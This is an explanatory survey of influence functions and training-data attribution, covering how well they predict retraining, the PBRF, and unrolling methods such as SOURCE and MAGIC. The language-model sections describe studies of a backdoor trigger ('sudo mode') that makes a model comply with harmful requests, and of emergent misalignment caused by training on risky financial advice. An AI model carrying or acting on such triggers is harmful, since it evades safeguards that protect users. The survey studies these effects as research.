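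A random sample gives every text an equal chance of being included but misses most of the important ones. A sample of 1 per cent of the corpus has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one of the ten most influential texts. These omissions matter because influence is concentrated. For the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of scanned sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence. The distribution also has a long tail, so a wider search will usually find higher scores.

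The alternative is to compute influence only for a shortlist of sequences chosen by text search. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of the text search score BM25 to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They estimated that, for most queries, a random search would have to cover about 5 million sequences to find ten as influential as the shortlist's top ten. But the shortlist leaves out texts that are related to the query in meaning and share few of its words. If two queries have different influential texts, the difference may also come from the search rather than the model.

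Bao and colleagues instead shortlisted candidates by similarity of meaning, using a separate network that turns each text into a list of numbers. When they asked a 3-billion-parameter model where fortune cookies come from, it wrongly answered China, and the most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies. The shortlist already favoured articles close to the question in meaning, so the match in topic is little evidence that the model itself connects texts by meaning.

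## Do influence scores predict what retraining would do?

Influence scores closely match the results of retraining for simple models whose loss has a single minimum. For deep networks, how closely they match depends on the network, the query and the retraining method.

### Close agreement in small models

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang first tested logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. The predicted changes closely matched the changes after retraining. LiSSA was also accurate, even though it sampled only part of the training set. For a support vector machine, scores from a smoothed hinge loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the effects of retraining.

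They then tested a model that broke the assumptions of the derivation, a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. It hadn't converged, since another 500,000 steps reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its loss also curved downwards in some directions, so they added damping. The Pearson correlation was 0.86. This was good evidence that the formula can still work when its assumptions don't fully hold, but the network was tiny by deep learning standards, with more than two training images for every parameter.

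### Weaker agreement in larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a series of larger models in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with Iris, a dataset of four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, which ruled out errors from approximating it. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one flower at a time and continued training from the parameters already reached for another 7,500 steps. The query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they compared predicted and actual effects for the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

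For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. The penalty curves upwards equally in every direction, so it removes flat directions from the loss. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping to the influence formula. Dividing by a tiny damped curvature can give a large predicted parameter change that brief retraining never produces.

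The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it dropped considerably in networks eight layers deep. Basu and colleagues found the same pattern in larger image classifiers, where they tested the 40 most influential training images for each query. The table gives Spearman correlations for two queries, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. The networks were trained with weight decay and are listed from the smallest to the deepest.

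| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The choice of query matters almost as much as the choice of network. For the small convolutional network, trained on a tenth of MNIST, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. They fell sharply when Basu and colleagues used training images with scores at the 30th percentile instead of the most influential ones. Weight decay didn't always raise the correlation. For the highest-loss query on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.69 for a ResNet-18 trained without weight decay and 0.42 for one trained with it.

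The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. For each of two queries, the model was retrained for two passes over the data without one of the 50 most influential images, and this was repeated for each image. The correlation between the influence scores and the resulting changes in loss was below 0.15 for both queries. But in a control run that continued training for two passes without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one image out of 1.2 million would have to change the loss by a comparable amount to be detectable. The ImageNet result therefore shows mainly that this kind of retraining is too noisy to test the scores.

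### Does curvature explain the errors?

Basu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to Taylor error, the gap between a function and its straight-line approximation. The formula uses the gradients and curvature at the trained parameters and assumes they stay about the same as the parameters change. The deeper Iris networks had a higher maximum curvature of the loss, and the predicted sizes of their parameter changes matched those from retraining less closely. In one of these networks, increasing weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

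This evidence is suggestive, but weight decay changes many things about a network at once. The largest curvature at the starting point is also only an indirect measure of error, because the approximation fails when the curvature changes as the minimum moves. In a steep quadratic bowl, the curvature is high but constant, and the formula gives the exact rate at which the minimum moves.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They suspect that the earlier trend came from a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They write in the text that curvature rose with width and depth, which would count against the curvature explanation, but in one figure caption they report no significant difference.

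Their replication is also limited, because they computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer after removing a flower. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem however deep the network is. Depth could therefore have little effect on their test even if it causes large errors when all the layers are retrained.

In larger networks, Epifano and colleagues also found poor agreement. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the results fell off sharply as the number of parameters grew. They blame the tests more than the scores, and give two reasons:

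- Spearman correlation can hide large errors. They show two networks that both reach about 0.85, one on Iris and one on MNIST. In the first, the estimates follow the actual changes apart from their scale, while in the second many of them are far off.
- Continuing from the trained parameters may not imitate training from scratch. On MNIST, the query's loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

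Basu and colleagues had checked the second point and found that the two kinds of retraining gave similar correlations. That check is not conclusive for large networks, where training from scratch takes too much compute to repeat often. The 2023 challenge weakens the claim that width and depth alone make the scores inaccurate, but it doesn't show that they are accurate in large networks.

### When retraining disagrees with itself

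All these tests treat the measured effect of removal as correct. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, asked whether that effect is stable. They trained small convolutional networks with weight decay to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and the letter A from the letter B. They computed every training image's influence on each of 200 test images and compared the results for pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

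For the digits, leave-one-out influence in one network had a Pearson correlation of only 0.04 with leave-one-out influence in the other. The two lists of the most influential tenth of the training images overlapped by 19 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Influence functions were just as unstable, with a correlation of 0.02. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size reduced agreement by a similar amount.

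The task probably worsened this result. The classifiers were at least 95 per cent accurate, so removing one of 1,000 images would hardly change most losses, and the ranking of such tiny effects could be mostly noise. Even so, a list of influential examples from one network may not apply to another network trained in the same way. This is compatible with the better results above, because the scores can track the effects of removal in each network even if those effects differ between networks. Basu and colleagues compared each network's scores with retraining that started from the same network, and for two small architectures the correlation varied little between starting values.

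K and Søgaard recommend averaging influence over many networks. For leave-one-out influence, the correlation between averages over two separate sets of 20 networks rose to 0.60 on the digits but stayed near zero on the letters. Averaging did not make influence functions any more stable, but it raised the correlation for the gradient dot product on the digits from 0.76 for single pairs of networks to 0.96.

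However, a stable method can still be inaccurate. Ranking training images by brightness, for example, would give the same list for every network but explain none of their predictions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and Reid, 2025) accounts for the randomness of training by defining attribution as how removing data changes the distribution of networks that training could produce.

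### Why the effects of a group need not add up

The influence function predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the predicted effects of removing each one. This sum can be much too small when the examples can replace one another, as two nearly identical photographs can.

The error can be calculated when the group consists of copies of one example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive an approximation for linear classifiers that extends the leverage correction for a single example. For m copies, it is

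group effect ≈ sum of individual predictions / (1 − m × leverage)

If each copy has a leverage of 0.01, the sum is 1 per cent too small for one copy. The true effect is twice the sum for 50 copies and ten times the sum for 90. As with a single example, the sum is too small because it still includes the curvature that the removed examples supplied.

Influence scores can rank groups of training examples correctly even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong, for instance if every group's effect is twice the prediction. Koh and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects for logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and pictures. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data, many of them made up of examples that shared a feature or belonged to the same cluster. The predictions were usually too small,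 but their Spearman correlations with the actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the correlations were so high, and they constructed other datasets in which the correlation was low or the summed scores had the wrong sign.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a term for interactions between examples in a group. The term raised the correlation with retraining by more than 55 per cent when half of the MNIST training data was removed from a logistic regression. Influence functions did not give good estimates for deep networks, with or without the term. In the fragility paper a year later, Basu, Pope and Feizi found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 for groups removed from a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST.

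The effects of groups of examples are easier to distinguish from the noise of retraining than the effects of single examples. The linear datamodelling score therefore uses retraining on random subsets, and EK-FAC's result in the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2 shows that influence scores for a language model can contain information about the effects of retraining. But a random subset usually keeps some examples of every kind. Removing all the top-ranked examples at once is a harder test, because it may leave no examples that could substitute for those removed.

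### Expected sources in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that the scores perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. For each query, they decided in advance which training examples ought to be the most influential, such as those from the same class, and checked whether one of them ranked first. They did not measure leave-one-out effects.

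The table gives the percentage of queries for which this happened with Llama 2. In the harmful-request task, the training data mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. In the backdoor task, a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests, and the expected examples were those with the same trigger. The last column gives results for ranking examples by how similar their activations are to the query's.

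| Task | LiSSA | DataInf | Gradient dot product | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 98 |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.1 | 98 |
| Emotions, five classes | 27 | 33 | 27 | 89 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72 | 73 | 72 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 43 | 26 | 43 | 100 |

The influence methods failed most clearly when 20 of the 250 examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24 to about 91 per cent, yet the methods almost never ranked one of those examples first. On the emotion task, their results were not far above the 20 per cent that guessing would give if the classes were equally common.

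The design favours activation similarity, however, because it assumes that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query. An example from another class can also be influential by helping the model learn the boundary between classes. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On emotions and a set of grammar exercises, the examples selected by activation similarity produced better models. This shows that they made better training sets, but not that activation similarity predicts the effect of retraining without them.

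Li and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor results:

- Approximation error: the Hessian may have far fewer curved directions than parameters, in which case even light damping reduces the score to roughly a gradient dot product. This fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and the dot product. They did not test EK-FAC, which handles curvature differently.
- Convergence: the accuracy of the influence methods was low and unstable during fine-tuning, and it is hard to say when the model has reached a minimum.
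- Parameter changes: fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. Li and colleagues infer that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour.

The third argument is a weak criticism of influence functions, because a score depends on the direction of the predicted movement as well as its length.

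### Removing or reweighting the selected data

Tests from 2025 and 2026 more often measure whether removing high-scoring examples changes a model more than removing random ones. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used conjugate gradients to find harmful examples in a dataset of human preferences. Removing them gave a modest 1.5 per cent increase in the accuracy of a retrained reward model, which learns to predict such preferences.

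In July 2026, a broader test by Rosser and Lee, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found much smaller effects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 25,000 examples of assistant responses. They then tried to trace seven behaviours to their training examples, including bold formatting, arguing both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of examples as ranked by EK-FAC and several other methods, and fine-tuned again. This rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing random examples did, except for refusing harmful requests.

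Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a case where they knew which training examples were the source of the harmful behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method of removal | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
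|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the financial advice than random selection, but retraining without the examples it chose reduced misaligned answers only slightly more than retraining without random ones. The method based on activation changes found slightly less of the advice than EK-FAC, but retraining without its choices left half as many misaligned answers. Counting how many known sources a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

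The judge's success in this control shows that filtering can work, so its failure on most of the seven behaviours needs another explanation. Rosser and Lee found that fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced all of them except refusal, though some were weaker. They suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these behaviours and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible, and even a perfect influence score could not find one. Their experiment compared selection methods and did not check whether the predicted effect sizes were right. It also used LoRA and a 1 per cent sample of the original fine-tuning data, so full training might give different results.

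Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also tested the direction of the predictions. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most increase or decrease the tendency of four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples, 2.5 per cent of the data, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction to the prediction. The effect did not increase steadily when they tried other weights either. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting those in random examples, so the scores had identified examples with some influence over the behaviour but failed to predict the effect of reweighting them.

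## If not the effect of retraining, what do influence scores measure?

In a deep network, an influence score estimates how the existing network would change if one training example were given a different weight while the parameters and other predictions were kept close to their current values. Bae and colleagues gave this answer in 2022, after splitting the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They concluded that the scores estimate this change accurately, although people usually want to know the effect of retraining.

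### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae and colleagues started with full retraining and altered it step by step until it became the calculation researchers actually run. Each step accounts for one part of the disagreement between the two.

The first change is to the starting point. Leave-one-out retraining normally starts from the original random parameters, which is called a cold start. An influence function describes movement away from the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, where training continues from those parameters without the example. If the loss has a single minimum, both end up there. A deep network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches. Suppose one parameter affects the loss on only one example, and fitting that example moved the parameter from 0 to 1. Training without the example leaves the parameter at 0 after a cold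 start but at 1 after a warm start, because no other example changes it. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to every curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of a warm start with this penalty.

The non-convergence gap is the effect of further training on a network that stopped before reaching a minimum. Bae and colleagues excluded this effect by replacing the training loss with a measure of how far the predictions have moved from their current values. The current parameters minimise this measure, so they change only if the example's weight changes.

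The last two parts are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and the losses as simple curves. Solver error comes from stopping methods such as LiSSA before they reach the exact solution.

The model that makes a single guess for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates all of this. Suppose that training stopped with the guess at 4.4, before it reached the mean of 4, and that λ is 0.25. The table shows the guess after removing the 10.

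| Calculation | New guess | Difference from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a cold start | 2.00 | |
| Retraining from a warm start | 2.00 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
| Adding the penalty on movement | 2.60 | 0.60 (proximity gap) |
| Excluding the effect of further training | 3.00 | 0.40 (non-convergence gap) |
| Linearising | 3.28 | 0.28 (linearisation error) |
| Solving the linear equation exactly | 3.28 | 0 (solver error) |

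Retraining lowers the guess by 2.4, but the influence function predicts a fall of 1.12. Approximation error accounts for 0.28 of the difference, and changes to the problem account for the remaining 1.00.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The guess of 3.00 is the result of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θₛ for the parameters at the end of training. For an extra weight ε on example z, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

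(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Setting ε to −1/n removes z, as before.

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data near their present values. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a curved loss rises above its tangent:

Dᵢ = (loss at new output) − (loss at old output) − (slope at old output) × (new output − old output)

For half the squared error, this is half the squared change in the prediction, and the true label cancels out. For the usual classification loss, this has the same effect as training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

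The second term is the loss on z multiplied by the change in its weight. When ε is negative, the minimum moves towards parameters that fit z less well. The third term is the penalty that corresponds to damping.

When ε is zero, the first and third terms are both zero at θₛ, their lowest possible value, so the trained parameters minimise this objective even if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues show that linearising the objective gives exactly the damped Gauss-Newton formula, so a computed influence score differs from the PBRF only because of linearisation and solver error.

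### How large the five parts are

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks including regression, image classification and language modelling. For each network, they removed 20 random training examples one at a time, carried out every step, and measured the average distance between the resulting networks' outputs on the training data. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the table has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the transformer has two layers with 256 dimensions. The autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, has eight layers.

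| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
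| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the image networks, the approximation errors are tiny compared with the gaps, but in the transformer, linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. Removing one random example is unlikely to produce gaps as large as some of these on its own. Much of the warm-start gap probably reflects variation between training runs, which supports the view that retraining measures more than the example's effect.

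They also compared influence scores with the actual changes in query loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
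| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

Twenty removals are too few to estimate any one of these correlations precisely, but the contrast between the PBRF and retraining appears in every network. The match with the PBRF is also imperfect. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 and Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggest that the scores predicted a few large effects well but ranked the small ones poorly. The removed examples were chosen at random, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the most influential ones, whose effects are easier to detect.

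In a further experiment, Bae and colleagues tested the non-convergence explanation by continuing training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracting one result from the other. Both runs included the effect of longer training, so the subtraction largely cancelled it. Across four datasets, the difference had a Pearson correlation with influence scores of 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining. The scores therefore do contain information about a real retraining effect, which is clearer once the effect of longer training is removed.

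### What a close match establishes

If influence scores match the PBRF, a user can trust them to describe the effects of small changes to the present model. Giving the top-ranked document slightly more weight, while keeping everything else roughly in place, would lower the query's loss more than giving that weight to any other document. Researchers can also compare approximations by how closely they match the PBRF, as Grosse and colleagues did to evaluate EK-FAC.

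Part of the agreement is built in, however. The user chooses the damping strength λ, and Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced linearisation and solver error but widened the proximity gap. A user can therefore improve the match by penalising movement more. One example among thousands also has so little weight that a straight-line approximation should work well. When they removed larger shares of the data, linearisation error rose sharply.

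The match is also little evidence of what a model would have learned without an example. In the earlier case, one example moved a parameter from 0 to 1. If the network now fits that example perfectly, the gradient of the example's loss is zero, so its influence score is zero and the PBRF predicts no change. But a network trained from the start without the example would have kept the parameter at 0, and might get a near-duplicate of the example wrong. The warm-start gap is therefore still an error for someone who wants to know whether a model would have learned a fact without a particular document. Setting aside the non-convergence gap is easier to justify, because few people want the effect of longer training mixed into an example's influence.

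Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't need the exact effect of retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. Checking the 20 per cent ranked highest under the PBRF found over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also did much better than random checking. This is good evidence that such rankings help find label errors. But when someone removes data to change a model's behaviour, success depends on how the model behaves after retraining.

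### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates how an example affects the end of training without assuming that training reached a minimum. It treats training as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to every step. Let r be the movement of the parameters per unit of weight taken away from z. If every step uses the full training set and has size η, then

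new r = r − η H r + η g_z

where H and g_z are the curvature and the gradient at that step's parameters. The last term is the direct effect of reducing z's weight in this step. The term −ηHr is the pull of the data as a whole back towards the original path.

With a curvature of 4, a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.1, r follows the same path as LiSSA's estimate and settles at 0.25, which is H⁻¹ g_z. In a direction where the curvature is 0.01 instead, r reaches only 63 after 1,000 steps, although H⁻¹ g_z is 100. Stopping at 63 is an error in LiSSA, which is meant to estimate H⁻¹ g_z, but 63 is the correct value for a network that stopped training after 1,000 steps.

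Mlodozeniec and Reid proved a general version of this convergence for training on random batches. As training continues, r approaches the influence function's value, plus a possible component along flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The loss doesn't have to be convex, but the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, the parameters must settle quickly enough at a local minimum, and z's gradient must have no component along the flat directions. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and flat directions contributed very little. This justifies influence functions in deep learning better than the classical argument does, though it still requires long enough training.

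### Approximate and exact unrolling

Unrolling normally requires the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no network larger than about 300,000 parameters on which anyone had done it exactly. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Over a segment of K steps, a direction with curvature σ then gets the weight

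(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

For 1,000 steps of size 0.1, this gives 0.25 for a curvature of 4 and 63 for a curvature of 0.01, the same as following every step. A damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.01 gives 0.249 and 50. An ordinary influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and damping approximates the effect of training for a limited number of steps. The proximity penalty thus does more than make a matrix invertible, provided that λ suits the training run.

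Later segments also weaken the effects of earlier ones. In the same example, another 1,000 steps would leave almost nothing of an earlier change in the high-curvature direction and 37 per cent of it in the flatter one. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much a pretraining example still matters after fine-tuning, while an influence function treats both stages as a single dataset.

SOURCE takes about N times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, where N is the number of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) it uses. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments, on models with up to 120 million parameters. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodelling score (LDS) than influence functions and the other methods they tested. Its advantage was clearest for networks trained for only three passes over noisy data or on two datasets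 in turn. All the methods did much worse when only one training example was removed.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly in *MAGIC*. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so the same data always produce the same network. The REPLAY algorithm then works backwards from the query's loss through every training step, recovering earlier states from a small number of stored ones. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on that query.

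For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with a random 1 per cent of the data removed each time, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes, whereas EK-FAC's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. These results suggest that linear approximation is not the main problem when little data is removed, which agrees with the small linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues found.

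Every retrained network in this test kept the original starting point and batch order, so the figures aren't directly comparable with scores averaged over many random starts. The removed examples were chosen at random, and accuracy fell as the share removed grew towards 20 per cent. MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, which often means altering the training procedure. One workaround treats the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but this ignores the effects of data used before then. Even an exact derivative can miss the example that moved one parameter from 0 to 1, because with long enough training any positive weight on that example would be enough to fit it, so a small change in the weight has almost no effect.

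Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 network that is 15 minutes on one processor, so a thousand queries would take more than ten days. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. One backward pass can handle a weighted combination of queries, so the method measures a limited number of combinations and estimates each query's scores from them. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the scores themselves, and another, SPELL, is designed to predict the effects of retraining. Each beat the alternatives for its purpose on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

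### Errors when the formula does not match the optimiser

Following the training run helps only if the calculation describes the steps that training took. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that most such methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while most modern models train with AdamW. AdamW adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore changes these averages as well as the parameters, and the change carries over into later steps.

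Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation for AdamW. To test it, they removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the true effects with the predictions. The table gives Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) they tried.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
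| MLP, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

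The AdamW formula did better in every case, but at a learning rate of 0.001 it was still nearly useless for the convolutional network. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to approximating each step with a straight line. A larger learning rate increases the error at each step, and a longer run gives the errors more time to build up. For examples used near the end of training, the formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. Its high scores don't contradict their results, because removing 1 per cent of the data throughout training is a different test from removing one example from one step.

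### One network or all the networks training could produce

MAGIC treats the random choices in training as fixed, while Mlodozeniec and Reid's distributional attribution lets them vary, so a user can ask how removing an example changes the average output, the spread between runs or the whole distribution.

Removing a training point can affect the average prediction and the disagreement between training runs differently. In a small regression task, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it much less but sharply increased the disagreement between runs. Ordinary influence scores, which predict a shift in the output, would not reveal the second point's importance. Mlodozeniec and Reid also used influence functions to choose MNIST images whose removal would make networks agree more, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

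On this view, poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining may be due more to the test than to the scores, because a few retrained networks cannot reveal so small a change in the distribution. This is a fair objection to tests that retrain once per example, but it does not apply where retraining has a large, repeatable effect that the scores fail to predict.

### Which target suits which purpose

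The PBRF is usually enough for checking labels or choosing examples for a person to read, and influence functions estimate it with one trained model. It also has an advantage over retraining for studying what a network encodes, because it concerns the network being studied, while retraining produces another network whose representations may differ.

Someone who wants to know why a particular model gave an answer, and what it would have answered with slightly different data, needs to estimate the effect of changing the data in that model's own training run. MAGIC is the most accurate method when there are only a few queries, but it requires the original data, the batch order and a smooth training procedure. Outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial model. SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints and is better suited to models trained in stages.

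A developer deciding what to remove before training the next model needs to know the average effect of the removal over new runs, and perhaps how it changes the spread of results. Averaging scores from several networks can help with the initial selection. Before deleting a large group of examples, the developer should also test the effect by retraining without them, because every method here extrapolates from a small change in the weight given to training examples.

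## Is an influential example the same as a similar one?

An influential training example doesn't have to resemble the query. A gradient-based score is high when the network treats the two alike, but it can also be high when the training example has a very large gradient, even if it barely resembles the query. This is easy to see in the last layer of a classifier, where the gradient splits into two simple parts.

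### Errors times features

The small CIFAR-10 classifier has 256 activations, or features, just before its output. Feature j has the value f_j, and the weight W_cj joins it to class c. The score for class c, s_c, is the sum of W_cj × f_j over all 256 features. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the class probabilities, p_c.

The loss is −log p_y, where y is the label. Its derivative with respect to s_c is

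e_c = p_c − 1 for the label, and e_c = p_c for every other class

These values form the output error, e, which is the gap between the network's probabilities and a perfect prediction. Increasing W_cj raises s_c at the rate f_j, so the gradient for that weight is e_c × f_j. Without curvature, the influence score is the dot product of the two gradients:

g_q · g_z = Σ_c Σ_j (e_q,c f_q,j)(e_z,c f_z,j) = (e_q · e_z) × (f_q · f_z)

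The score is therefore the similarity of the output errors multiplied by the similarity of the features. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives this for logistic regression, where the features are the inputs themselves. K-FAC keeps the product form, giving (e_q · S⁻¹ e_z) × (f_q · A⁻¹ f_z), but the exact Hessian generally does not. In a fully connected network, every earlier layer contributes a similar product, made from its input activations and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The score for the whole network is the sum of the products from all layers.

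Labels affect the score through the output error, which is negative for an example's own class and positive for all the others. If two examples have the same label, every term in e_q · e_z is therefore positive. If the features are also never negative, like the pixels of the handwritten digits, every training photograph labelled "car" gets a positive last-layer score for a query labelled "car".

A related product appears in the prediction itself. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a last layer trained with a weight-decay penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Once the gradient reaches zero, the query's score for class c is exactly

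s_c = Σ_i (−e_i,c / 2λn) × (f_i · f_q)

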